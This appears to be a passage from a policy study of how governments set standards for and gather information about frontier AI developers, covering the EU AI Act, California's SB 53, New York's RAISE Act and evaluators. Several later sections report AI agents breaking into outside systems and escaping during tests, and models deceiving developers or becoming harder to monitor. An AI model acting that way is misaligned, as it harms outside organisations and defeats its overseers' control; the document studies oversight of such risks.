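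Ireland's financial regulator at first rarely used its power to impose penalties, so it had less effective variety than the statute suggested, and more powers would have done little for it. An investigator should therefore look at what an agency has done in recent years as well as what the law permits. However, an unused power may still be working as a threat. If firms correct their breaches after a warning, an agency may never need to take away a licence.

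Effective variety also has drawbacks. Chin and colleagues point out that organisations often restrict what their members may do to keep them working towards the same goal. For example, a duty to consult firms before every order protects the firms from arbitrary decisions but leaves the agency with fewer responses it can use quickly.

### Responses that arrive too late

A regulator can respond correctly but too late to prevent harm. Suppose a faulty product starts to injure people 90 days after its release. The regulator takes 60 days to detect the fault and 45 to decide what to do, and the firm takes another 30 to withdraw the product. The withdrawal is complete 135 days after release, so people are injured even if nobody makes a mistake.

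The regime has to save at least 45 days. An instant withdrawal would save only 30, but detecting the fault in 15 days instead of 60 would save exactly 45. Delays add up rather than multiply, so a day saved at any stage is worth the same. The best stage to improve is the one where saving a day takes the fewest resources.

Ashby explained why some regulators are bound to be late. A mouse can run to its hole when it notices a cat, before the cat strikes, but a thermostat responds to a cold draught only after the room has begun to cool. Such a regulator can never be perfect, because it responds to errors, and the better it works, the fewer errors it has to respond to. This is acceptable where harm comes in degrees, since small errors give warning of large ones. Where the first error could be a disaster, the regulator has to watch for causes, as an inspector does when testing a lorry's brakes.

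Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, see the same difficulty with AI, since by the time people understand what a system can do and how it affects the world, it may be too late to intervene effectively. They argue that the case for strong action can even weaken as evidence accumulates, just as closing borders does most good before a disease has spread. But early action relies on poorer information, so it will more often be mistaken. It is easier to justify when officials can reverse it and the harm it aims to prevent would be permanent.

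### Where firms would push back

A firm that wants to weaken control can use the series model to find where a reduction would have the most effect. In the original example, lowering detection by 0.1 lowers control by 0.072, a third of the total. But the firm will also consider which component is cheapest to undermine. It might lobby for a looser standard, hide evidence or challenge every penalty in court.

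The first component to fail may look strong beforehand. Suppose that a regime has probabilities of 0.5 for the standard, 0.9 for detection and 0.8 for correction, which multiply to give a 0.36 probability of control. The standard is then the component most worth improving. But the firms supply most of the data, and they start to conceal breaches once penalties become serious. Detection falls to 0.3 and control to 0.12, so detection is now the component most worth improving.

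To assess the risk that firms will distort the information a regulator receives, an investigator can estimate what distortion would cost them and compare official figures with an independent source, such as the patient surveys of English emergency waits. Because successful concealment leaves few traces, any estimate of a detector's strength under pressure will be less certain than a list of its equipment.

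### Is variety only a metaphor?

Critics can fairly object that nobody can count the variety of an institution. A forged record and a hidden record might count as one disturbance or two, and the choice changes the result. *Ashby's law of requisite variety* (Berrisford, 2019) calls attempts to apply the law to institutions and nations "more art than science". An awkward example is Ashby's own conclusion that Hitler's control over Germany amounted to "just 1 man-power". He admitted that this still needed testing, but it is hard to see how anyone could test it.

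Ashby's law is a theorem about how one can arrange outcomes in a table, so no experiment could refute it, but people can dispute whether a particular table describes a particular regime. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* argues that a single audit cannot control AI agents that keep finding new ways to act, and rightly calls this a qualitative application of the law, not a proof. Telukunta and colleagues go further and want companies to certify human oversight by showing that its variety matches that of their AI agents. This would require a way of counting variety that gives two auditors the same result.

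Kumar and colleagues provide a rare test of how well such theory predicts. They wrote down 83 specific predictions before running their experiments and were able to test 81. Fifty results went in the expected direction, but only 32 met the numerical threshold set in advance. The theory led them to an important variable, what the judge could see, but predicted the size of its effects poorly.

Variety is probably best used in the same modest way in the study of regulation. An investigator can ask whether two situations that need different responses look the same to the regulator, or whether the regulator has only one response to both. Neither question requires counting every possible situation or response.

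The probabilities in the series model are also uncertain, but ranking the components may not require exact values. If experts agree only that the probability for detection is between 0.1 and 0.4 and those for the other two components are between 0.6 and 0.95, detection has the lowest probability whatever the true values are. If the ranges overlap, the model cannot identify the weakest component, and it may be worth paying for better estimates before repairs.

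## Standard-setting for frontier AI developers

Officials who oversee frontier AI developers seldom have a numerical limit to check against, like the factory inspector's 30 milligrams per litre. Current rules mostly require developers to assess dangers and publish their plans for dealing with them. Nobody appears to have published a full application of Hood's scheme to these rules, so conclusions about AI rules drawn from the scheme have had less scrutiny than those about dogs or drinking water.

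An *outcome standard* requires a result, such as keeping the solids in waste water below a set limit. A *process standard* requires certain actions, such as testing the water every week. A *disclosure standard* requires the firm to reveal information, such as the test results. If a factory tests weekly and publishes the results, but its water exceeds the limit, it breaches only the outcome standard.

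### The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

The EU AI Act has bound developers that offer general-purpose models in Europe since August 2025, wherever the company is based. Every such developer has to document its models and publish a summary of the training data, with some exceptions for open-source models. Heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Under the Act's timetable, the European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties through its AI Office in August 2026.

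The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks". This resembles an outcome standard, but the Act does not state how much risk may remain. The AI Office would have to judge whether a company's safeguards are adequate for a risk that nobody has measured.

The Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, fills part of the gap. Independent experts drafted it after consulting about a thousand participants, including developers and campaign groups. A company that signs its safety chapter must consider four risks in particular: help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, help with cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation, and loss of human control over the model. The company writes a framework with its own criteria for acceptable risk and sends the AI Office a report on each model. Officials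 can then compare the report with the framework, and the framework with the Code.

The Code sets out the process in some detail but largely lets the company decide the most important level, which is how much risk is acceptable. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused in 2025. A company that does not sign must still obey the Act and show in some other way that it does.

### California and New York

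California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers anyone who has trained, or begun training, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. As the National Law Review explains, the most demanding duties fall on "large frontier developers", whose revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. A well-funded start-up with no revenue yet could therefore train a very powerful model and have to do little more than issue a report when releasing it.

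A large developer has to write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. An analysis of the bill for the California Assembly describes these as risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. These figures only identify the dangers the company has to write about, and do not set an outcome standard. According to the same analysis, the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for what companies disclose.

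Under SB 53, the state can check whether a company's framework covers the topics the law requires and whether the company follows that framework. Suppose one company promises never to release a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon, while a rival promises only to consider extra safeguards for such a model. If both release such a model, the first has broken the law and the second may not have. Stronger promises therefore carry more legal risk, which gives every company a reason to prefer vague wording.

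New York's RAISE Act was stricter when the legislature passed it in June 2025. It would have forbidden a large developer to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That was close to an outcome standard, although a court would have had to decide what "unreasonable" meant. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it. The agreed amendments brought the law much closer to SB 53, with similar tests of computing power and revenue, and replaced the prohibition with a duty to write and publish a framework. They also set a start date of 1 January 2027.

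Federal law can override, or pre-empt, state law. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal a state statute. Congress had not settled the matter by September 2026, when California's governor, Gavin Newsom, complained of "inaction by Congress" in *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026). Illinois has meanwhile joined the other two states. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the three states' laws and finds that all rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports.

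### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed an accord on what his administration calls "super intelligence". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes the terms more critically as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

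The accord originally had no deadlines, but the companies agreed on some in early December. Stan (2026) lists them in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. By 31 December each company is to form a team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 each is to have "minimum internal standards" for those controls in place and should aim to have held a board committee meeting to review compliance.

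The word "internal" suggests that each company will write its own minimum, so all six could meet the deadline with six different standards. The order of the dates is also odd, because an auditor who starts in December may have no agreed minimum to audit against until the end of January. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

A proper outcome standard would suit one topic in the accord, unintended access to computer systems. The companies agreed to protections against such access, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). An AI agent's entry into somebody else's system without permission is a yes-or-no matter, so a government could set a limit of zero and treat every case as a breach. The accord does not make such entry an offence.

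| Regime | Force in December 2026 | One duty | What an overseer could compare |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Binding | Assess and mitigate systemic risks | Safeguards with an unstated level of acceptable risk |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary way to comply with the Act | Set criteria for acceptable risk | Report on a model with the company's criteria |
| SB 53 | Binding | Write, publish and follow a framework | Conduct with the company's framework |
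| RAISE Act | Due to bind from 1 January 2027 | Write and publish a framework | Conduct with the company's framework |
| White House Accord | Voluntary | Set minimum internal standards | Controls with the company's own minimum |

### What the developers write

Leading developers published safety frameworks before any law required them. Anthropic issued its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework in 2024. In most of these documents, the company names a dangerous capability, describes how it will test for it, and lists the safeguards it promises to put in place if a model has that capability.

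Anthropic had to apply its policy in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. One threshold in the policy concerned models that could significantly help someone with a basic technical background make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's tests did not establish that the model had crossed this threshold, but the company could not rule this out, so it applied the stricter safeguards. Anthropic ran the whole control loop itself, choosing the threshold, running the tests, judging the results and deciding what to do. Under a law such as SB 53, a government's role is to check that the company is operating this loop.

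SB 53 is close to Braithwaite's enforced self-regulation, except that it does not require a public agency to approve the company's framework. A weak framework can therefore satisfy the law if it covers the required topics and the company follows it.

A company can also loosen its own standard, though SB 53 requires it to publish any material change and give reasons. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework allowed the company to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, subject to conditions that included a public acknowledgement. A company understandably would not want to be the only careful one, but a standard with this exception can fall to the level of the least careful competitor when the public most needs it.

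Companies are also hard to compare. Anthropic has used "AI Safety Levels", OpenAI "High" and "Critical" capability, and Google DeepMind "critical capability levels", each with its own definitions and tests. An official can ask whether each company kept its promises but cannot easily tell which promised the most.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, defends leaving this much to the developers. Rules made too early may entrench policies that do not work, but rules made too late leave people exposed, a problem the report calls an evidence dilemma for governments. SB 53 is meant to ease the dilemma by producing evidence. The companies, which have much of the expertise, design the safety practices and disclose their reasons, and public bodies check the companies' claims.

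On this view, SB 53 should be judged partly by what legislators learn from it. That is a reasonable defence of a first law, but its strength depends on how specific the frameworks are. Legislators can learn a good deal from a company's test methods and thresholds, but almost nothing from a promise to act responsibly. Ziosi et al. list the required level of detail among the choices California still has to make.

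### A threshold that decides who is covered

The most precise number in SB 53 is its training-compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Developers may legally cross it, but doing so brings more duties, much as motorcyclists need a full licence above a certain engine size. People often mistake the threshold for a safety limit.

A developer can estimate in advance which side of the line a model will fall on. For a standard language model, the number of operations in the main training run is roughly

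*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

where *N* is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and *D* is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. A model with 400 billion parameters and 40 trillion tokens takes about 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (4 × 10¹³) = 9.6 × 10²⁵ operations, just under California's threshold. With 42 trillion tokens the figure is 1.008 × 10²⁶, and the law applies. The extra 5 per cent of data is unlikely to make the model noticeably more dangerous. Both versions are far above the European threshold, which is ten times lower.

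Legislators chose compute as a proxy for capability because models trained with more of it have generally been more capable, and because a company knows the figure before anyone can test the finished model. A compute threshold also spares small firms and universities, which cannot afford such large training runs. But it ignores how people will use the model. Newsom vetoed a broader California bill in 2024 for a similar reason. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) recalls that he objected to strict standards based on a model's size without enough attention to whether it was used in high-risk settings.

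### How the threshold ages

*California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), by the law firm Orrick, warned that SB 53 was prone to "scope creep" and would cover more and more companies as cheaper computing and continued investment pushed more models over its fixed threshold.

The Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* raised the opposite problem. Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute, and the foundation puts the improvement at a doubling of efficiency about every 16 months. If a capability takes 10²⁶ operations today, then after *t* months it will take

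*C*(*t*) = 10²⁶ × 2^(−*t*/16)

This gives 5 × 10²⁵ after 16 months and 1.25 × 10²⁵ after four years. By then, a model as powerful as the ones the law was written for would need only an eighth of the threshold. The two warnings are compatible because a fixed threshold can cover a growing number of large, inefficient models and still miss smaller ones that are just as capable.

Evidence for the second problem appeared before the law's first review. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, stated that most of the Claude models released that year had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that had advanced the frontier. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that he credited rapid algorithmic progress. SB 53 counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run, and an Anthropic employee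 clarified that Kaplan's figure does too, according to a forum discussion of the announcement (backslashN, *backslashN's Shortform*, 2026).

Anthropic probably remains covered, because one model above the threshold is enough to make a company a frontier developer. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter in the same discussion, guesses that Anthropic's largest models did exceed 10²⁶. But a developer must publish a transparency report only for each new model above the threshold, so most of Anthropic's 2026 releases would have fallen outside that duty. Anthropic publishes long reports on its models anyway, so the gap matters more for companies that would not do so voluntarily.

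A company that trains only efficient models could escape SB 53. The European threshold would cover any model trained with between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations. The Commission can also designate a model trained with less compute as a systemic risk, and it can change the threshold without new legislation. In California, only the legislature can change the definition. The Department of Technology must recommend updates by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*.

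### What could replace compute

The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* requires the department to weigh several criteria in its review. Companies should, if possible, be able to tell before training whether the law will cover them. The test should be simple, and outsiders should be able to verify it. Compute does well on the first two criteria but less well on verification, since Kaplan said that public estimates of the compute used for Claude models had usually been too high.

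One candidate is *pretraining loss*, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November 2026 that developers use loss, among other measurements, to set "common limits". Each company would promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI had reached some milestone. Unlike the threshold in SB 53, such a limit would be a standard, because crossing it too early would itself be a breach.

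Kaplan (2026), a scientist at Anthropic, welcomes the proposal in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* but argues that loss is a poor limit by itself because it doesn't account for the reinforcement learning that follows. According to figures from Radar Digital, three successive versions of Claude Sonnet (3.5, 3.6 and 3.7) had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its reasoning model o3 but scored 137 against o3's 149. These comparisons are rough, because the companies measure loss on different data and the index combines tests run in different ways. They still show that two models with the same loss can differ a good deal in what they can do.

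Kaplan warns that a limit on loss could also lead developers to rely more on reinforcement learning, which may bring its own safety problems. Some English hospitals similarly changed their practices in response to targets.

Anthropic would rather combine measures of what the finished model can do, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much of the work of building new AI systems it does. These are closer to the dangers people worry about, but nobody can measure them before training, and the results depend on who runs the tests and how hard they try. A legislature could keep a lower compute threshold to decide which companies must test their models, and use capabilities to decide what safeguards each model needs. Companies with harmless models would bear some of the cost of testing, but a dangerous model built with a new training method would be less likely to escape the rules.

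### Should the state write the standards?

In November 2026 California published recommendations from its Government Operations Agency that would end much of the developers' discretion (summarised in Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). The state, rather than the companies, would set baseline standards for every AI company, and independent bodies would test models throughout training and use. The state could also cap *recursive self-improvement*, in which an AI system designs its own successor without human input. Most of these proposals would need new legislation.

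Newsom compares letting AI developers set their own standards to letting a fox guard the henhouse. A company will tend to accept too much risk because others would bear part of the harm. A public minimum standard would also keep less careful companies from undercutting careful ones. Recent events support the case for one, as Pho (2026) notes in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover a hack involving OpenAI's models.

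The main objection is that officials may not know what to require. There is no agreed measure of how dangerous a model is, and a test that is informative this year may be trivial next year. A detailed rule could keep companies running outdated tests while a new danger goes unexamined. Companies might also have to run several versions of the same test, because California's baseline would apply alongside European rules and those of other states.

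An imperfect standard can still be useful. Many complained that the European pesticide limit was too strict, but it gave everyone a number to compare with the laboratory's results. A few crude requirements for AI developers, such as a minimum set of tests before release, might work the same way if someone revises them often.

### Licensed private regulators

A third group of proposals would give much of the work to private bodies. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, set out the idea in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). A government decides what outcomes it wants and licenses private regulators that can achieve them. Each AI developer must hire one of these regulators, which writes detailed rules and checks compliance. The regulators compete to find cheaper and better methods, and the government can withdraw the licence of any that fails to achieve the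 required outcomes.

Competition among private regulators could attract experts whom a civil service would struggle to hire. But developers choose and pay the regulator, so they may prefer a lenient one. Credit-rating agencies had a similar conflict of interest before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid them to rate mortgage securities and many of the highest-rated ones failed. Hadfield and Clark rely on the government to catch lenient regulators by measuring outcomes. That should work for common harms such as traffic accidents, but when the harm is a rare catastrophe, lax and strict regulators may have identical records for years.

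The policy analyst Dean Ball proposed a voluntary scheme in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Developers could choose to submit to oversight by a private body authorised by the government, and in return would get protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. This protection gives companies a reason to join, but it also removes some of the pressure that lawsuits put on them, so the public would be worse off if the private body's standards were weak. Because joining is voluntary, the companies with the worst practices could also stay out.

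On 9 September 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 813, which sets criteria for recognising independent organisations that verify AI systems, and AB 1405, which creates a register of AI auditors. Telecompaper's *Californian law-makers back voluntary AI safety framework with third-party checks* describes SB 813 as voluntary for developers. The state has until 1 January 2029 to set up the register, and from that date auditors must be registered to carry out the audits it covers.

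Xinhua reports that OpenAI supported both laws and asked Congress for mandatory national requirements based on capability. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them because California would have its own auditing regime while national and international standards were still developing. Its complaint about fragmentation is fair, but waiting for those standards also has drawbacks.

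Auditors still need someone to write the standard they audit against. Both California laws define the audits they cover as checks on the controls a company needs to comply with state law. For catastrophic risk, that law is SB 53, which mostly requires a company to follow its own framework. Even an independent, skilled auditor could therefore end up checking a company against a document the company wrote. *Regulatory Markets* and California's November recommendations, on which Hadfield was one of the expert advisers, both say that private bodies can do the checking but the government has to decide what they check for.

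## Information-gathering about frontier AI developers

A government that sets rules for AI developers must also find out whether they follow them. A water inspector can sample a river without the factory's help, but most of what an AI inspector needs is on the developer's computers. Outsiders may not know that an unreleased model exists. Governments therefore depend on detectors that the developers partly control.

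The table sorts the main detectors by Hood's four resources.

| Resource | Detector | Who controls the information |
|---|---|---|
| Nodality | System cards and other published reports | The developer chooses most of the tests and writes the text |
| Nodality | Complaints and tips | The informant decides whether to speak, but knows only part of the story |
| Authority | Formal requests for documents | Officials choose the questions, and the developer writes the answers |
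| Authority | Incident reports | The developer decides whether an event meets the legal definition |
| Treasure | Paid outside evaluation | The paymaster sets the task, and the developer provides access |
| Organisation | A government's own testers | Officials choose the tests, and the developer supplies the model |

### What developers publish

A *system card* is a report that a developer publishes when it releases a model. It usually covers the dangers the developer tested for, the results and the safeguards it added. Regulators can read it for free, as can academics, journalists and rival developers, who may notice a weak test before regulators do. Developers began publishing system cards voluntarily, so in Hood's terms the cards were nodal receivers. SB 53 now requires a transparency report for each new model above its compute threshold, so California also gets some of the same information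 through authority.

The developer decides which tests to run and how much effort to put into eliciting the model's best performance. Suppose that a model completes a hacking task in 10 per cent of attempts. A company that allows it one attempt will report a success rate of 10 per cent, while a company that allows ten independent attempts and counts any success will report about 65 per cent (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Both system cards would be accurate, but a reader could compare them only if both stated the number of attempts.

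Outsiders can repeat some of the tests once a model is on sale, but not when a company uses the model only internally. SB 53 requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of how they assess catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. The public does not receive these summaries, and the company still makes the assessment.

The AI Office has also opened channels through which others can report problems. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) lists a complaint tool for the public, a whistleblower tool, and a channel for *downstream providers*, the companies that build products on another company's model. A downstream provider can complain if a developer's technical documents, copyright policy or cybersecurity fall short. These companies use the models every day and suffer commercially when the documents are poor, so they may notice faults that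 a regulator would miss. But they know little about how the developer trains or tests its models, and they may not want to annoy a supplier they depend on.

### Powers to demand documents and models

Article 91 of the AI Act lets the Commission require documents and information from a developer. According to the European Commission's *Article 91*, a request must state its legal basis, its purpose, the information required and a deadline. The Commission therefore has to know enough to ask good questions. A company asked how it monitors customers has no obligation to volunteer a problem with how it monitors its own experiments.

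Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate a model directly. It can demand access through the interface customers use or by other technical means, including access to source code. The AI Office can use this power when documents are not enough to establish whether a company complies, or when it is investigating a systemic risk. A warning from the Scientific Panel can prompt such an investigation. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* describes the panel as a body of 60 independent experts.

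The European Commission calls technical dialogues with developers "a first tool of choice" in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* and reserves its formal powers for cases where dialogue is not enough. Dialogue is quick, and engineers may speak more freely when nobody is building a case against them, but the company can decide how much to reveal.

Before August 2026, the AI Office could not compel access to a model. OpenAI offered the Commission access to a new model, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*, while Anthropic was under pressure to share Claude Mythos, whose hacking abilities worried officials. A Commission spokesperson promised that the Commission would secure access "if needed" once its enforcement powers took effect. Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*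 that Anthropic did offer Mythos to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

Article 92 of the EU AI Act lets the AI Office demand access to a model, but the Office still depends on the developer to supply the right version. Tests of a version with all its safeguards switched on show what an ordinary customer could do with it, but they show much less about what a thief with a stolen copy or the developer's own staff could do.

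### The AI Office's first formal requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler is a lawyer whose firm represents AI companies in Europe. The date fits what Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv later that week. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) reports that the Commission announced the requests on 1 September, so the later date in some coverage is that of the announcement.

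The requests went to companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, gives the total as more than 30. The Commission did not name the companies. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* shows that they did not all receive the same questions. More than 30 had to explain how they comply with copyright rules. Virkkunen said the Commission had contacted developers that had not published the required summary of their training data or had ignored informal questions about copyright.

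The Commission asked a smaller group, which included some developers of the most advanced models, about safety and security. Its questions covered how they prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. Virkkunen said that some developers received no such request because the Commission had already been in close contact with them. Even if the list of recipients were public, a company's absence from it would therefore not show whether officials were satisfied with that company.

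Most of the safety questions were about the developers' own detectors. This is a sensible use of a small staff, since checking whether a company monitors its models takes less work than monitoring them directly. But in a written reply, a company describes what it believes, or wants officials to believe, about its monitoring. To learn whether the monitoring works, someone would have to stage a misuse of the model and see whether the company notices.

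In October the Commission went back to OpenAI and Anthropic with questions about incidents that summer in which their AI agents had broken into the systems of outside organisations, including the model-hosting company Hugging Face. Both companies had already provided documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged these insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of Euronews' reporting, *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). By late November the Commission was asking how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

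In early December, more than four months after the companies disclosed the incidents, the Commission was still assessing their replies. A spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information", so it had not yet used Article 92. People quoted in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) said formal proceedings could open in December or January.

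Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers the incidents, because it exempts research and the agents escaped during tests. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presents the case as a test of how far the rules extend. Whether the Act applies will affect detection as well as punishment, because Article 91 is a power to check compliance, and a company outside the Act has no obligations under it to check.

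In an open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarises, several civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell argue that the heaviest duties in the Act rest on what developers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to verify those declarations, for example on how much compute a company used and what its tests found. Verification would go further than more requests for information, because even a well-drafted request produces another declaration.

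### When a developer must report an incident

Incident reports can give officials information they would not have known to request. The AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and the Code of Practice sets deadlines for these reports for the companies that sign it. The table compares the Code with the two state laws.

| | EU Code of Practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) |
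|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives the report | AI Office | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Triggers | Death, serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment, serious cybersecurity breach, serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Death or injury from tampering with or theft of a model or from loss of control, harm from a catastrophic risk, some cases of a model deceiving its developer | A list modelled on California's |
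| Deadline | 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
| The clock starts when the company | Learns that its model was involved | Discovers the incident | Determines that an incident has occurred |

The European deadlines are shorter for a broken power grid than for a death, perhaps because damage to infrastructure can spread quickly. The Code also requires a final report within 60 days of the incident's resolution. Developers send reports to the AI Office through a secure platform called EU SEND, according to the European Commission's guidance for developers.

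California's SB 53 gives developers longer to report incidents than New York's law does, but its triggers are a more serious limit on what the state learns. A developer has to report the theft of a model, or a loss of control over one, only if it results in death or injury. Deception is reportable only if a model deceives its own developer to get around the developer's controls, and does so in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Tests designed to bring out such behaviour are excluded. An agent that breaks into another company without hurting anyone can therefore fall outside the law, while the European Code would require developers to report a serious cyberattack within five days.

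Every reporting deadline in the table runs from when the company learns or decides something. Suppose two companies discover the same kind of break-in on the same day. One concludes after a day that it was a serious incident, while the other investigates for three weeks before concluding the same. New York's rule would require the first to report by the fourth day and the second by the twenty-fourth. A regulator could reduce this difference by requiring a short preliminary notice as soon as a company suspects an incident, though it would then receive more false alarms.

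The summer's incidents show how private reporting can leave officials who don't receive the reports uninformed. According to 高, Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company blog post. Commission officials said on 31 July that both companies had told them about their incidents before the news became public (Foo, 2026). The two accounts are compatible if the Commission knew and the Parliament did not. But nobody outside the Commission could check how early the private notice came or how complete it was.

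### Paying for evaluation

Governments can also buy information. The Act's preamble, as reproduced by SpringLex (2024), allows the AI Office to have independent experts carry out evaluations on its behalf. In 2025 the Commission invited bids for about €9 million of technical help with AI safety, divided mainly by type of risk. A biology specialist may be useful for only a few weeks each year, so hiring one for a project can make more sense than employing one permanently.

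Who controls an evaluation depends on who pays for it. If the AI Office hires the evaluator, officials can choose a test that the developer would rather avoid, whereas a developer that hires its own, as each company will hire its own auditor under the White House Accord, can define the task narrowly. In both cases the evaluator needs access, and an expert with a week of ordinary customer access will learn less than one with a month, full computing resources and a version of the model without safeguards.

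The most obvious gap is the lack of rewards for informants. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers between 10 and 30 per cent of the money it collects in cases with penalties above $1 million. None of the three AI regimes in the table has a similar scheme. Copying it would not help much in California, where the maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million per violation. Even 30 per cent of that is probably less than many senior researchers at frontier developers earn in a year, and informants would risk their careers.

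### A government's own testers

Employing its own testers gives a government more control over the tests, and those testers can find flaws that developers have missed. In 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government testing body, found two previously unknown security flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent. Combined with another weakness, they could have let an attacker take over a user's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed them within one business day, according to its own account, *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025). OpenAI cooperated with the testers, who were looking for flaws that it also wanted to remove. Developers could be more resistant to a test that might delay a profitable release.

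The EU AI Office has few people to test AI models. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, puts its evaluation unit at 36 people. Virkkunen told the European Parliament earlier in 2026 that the AI Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds. The figures of 36 and over 40 may cover slightly different groups or dates. A report by the policy group Pour Demain, cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, recommends at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

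Britain's AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff by 2025, but the government set it up without legal power to require developers to provide their models. It began with £100 million, while its American counterpart began with up to $10 million, which Congress provided in 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic each employ thousands of people. Total headcount exaggerates their advantage over the institutes, because most of these employees do not test models for safety, but the companies' safety testers can also question the engineers who built a model and run tests on it every day.

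Whether 36 people are enough depends on what they have to do. Suppose a thorough evaluation takes six people eight weeks. The staff could then finish about 39 evaluations a year if they did nothing else, which might cover the most important releases. But they also read developers' safety frameworks, draft requests and assess the replies. If this takes three-quarters of their time, they can finish fewer than ten evaluations a year. The AI Office has added outside expertise by appointing Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, as its lead scientific adviser on testing and other matters. But extra people and expertise help little without adequate access to the models.

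### Assessors inside the companies

Some outside evaluators now work inside AI developers. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six people from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic compared them to the examiners whom US bank regulators station inside large banks. The company explains in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. It gives its other evaluators less access and less freedom to publish.

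OpenAI followed in November with four embedded assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings. OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask to delay publication.

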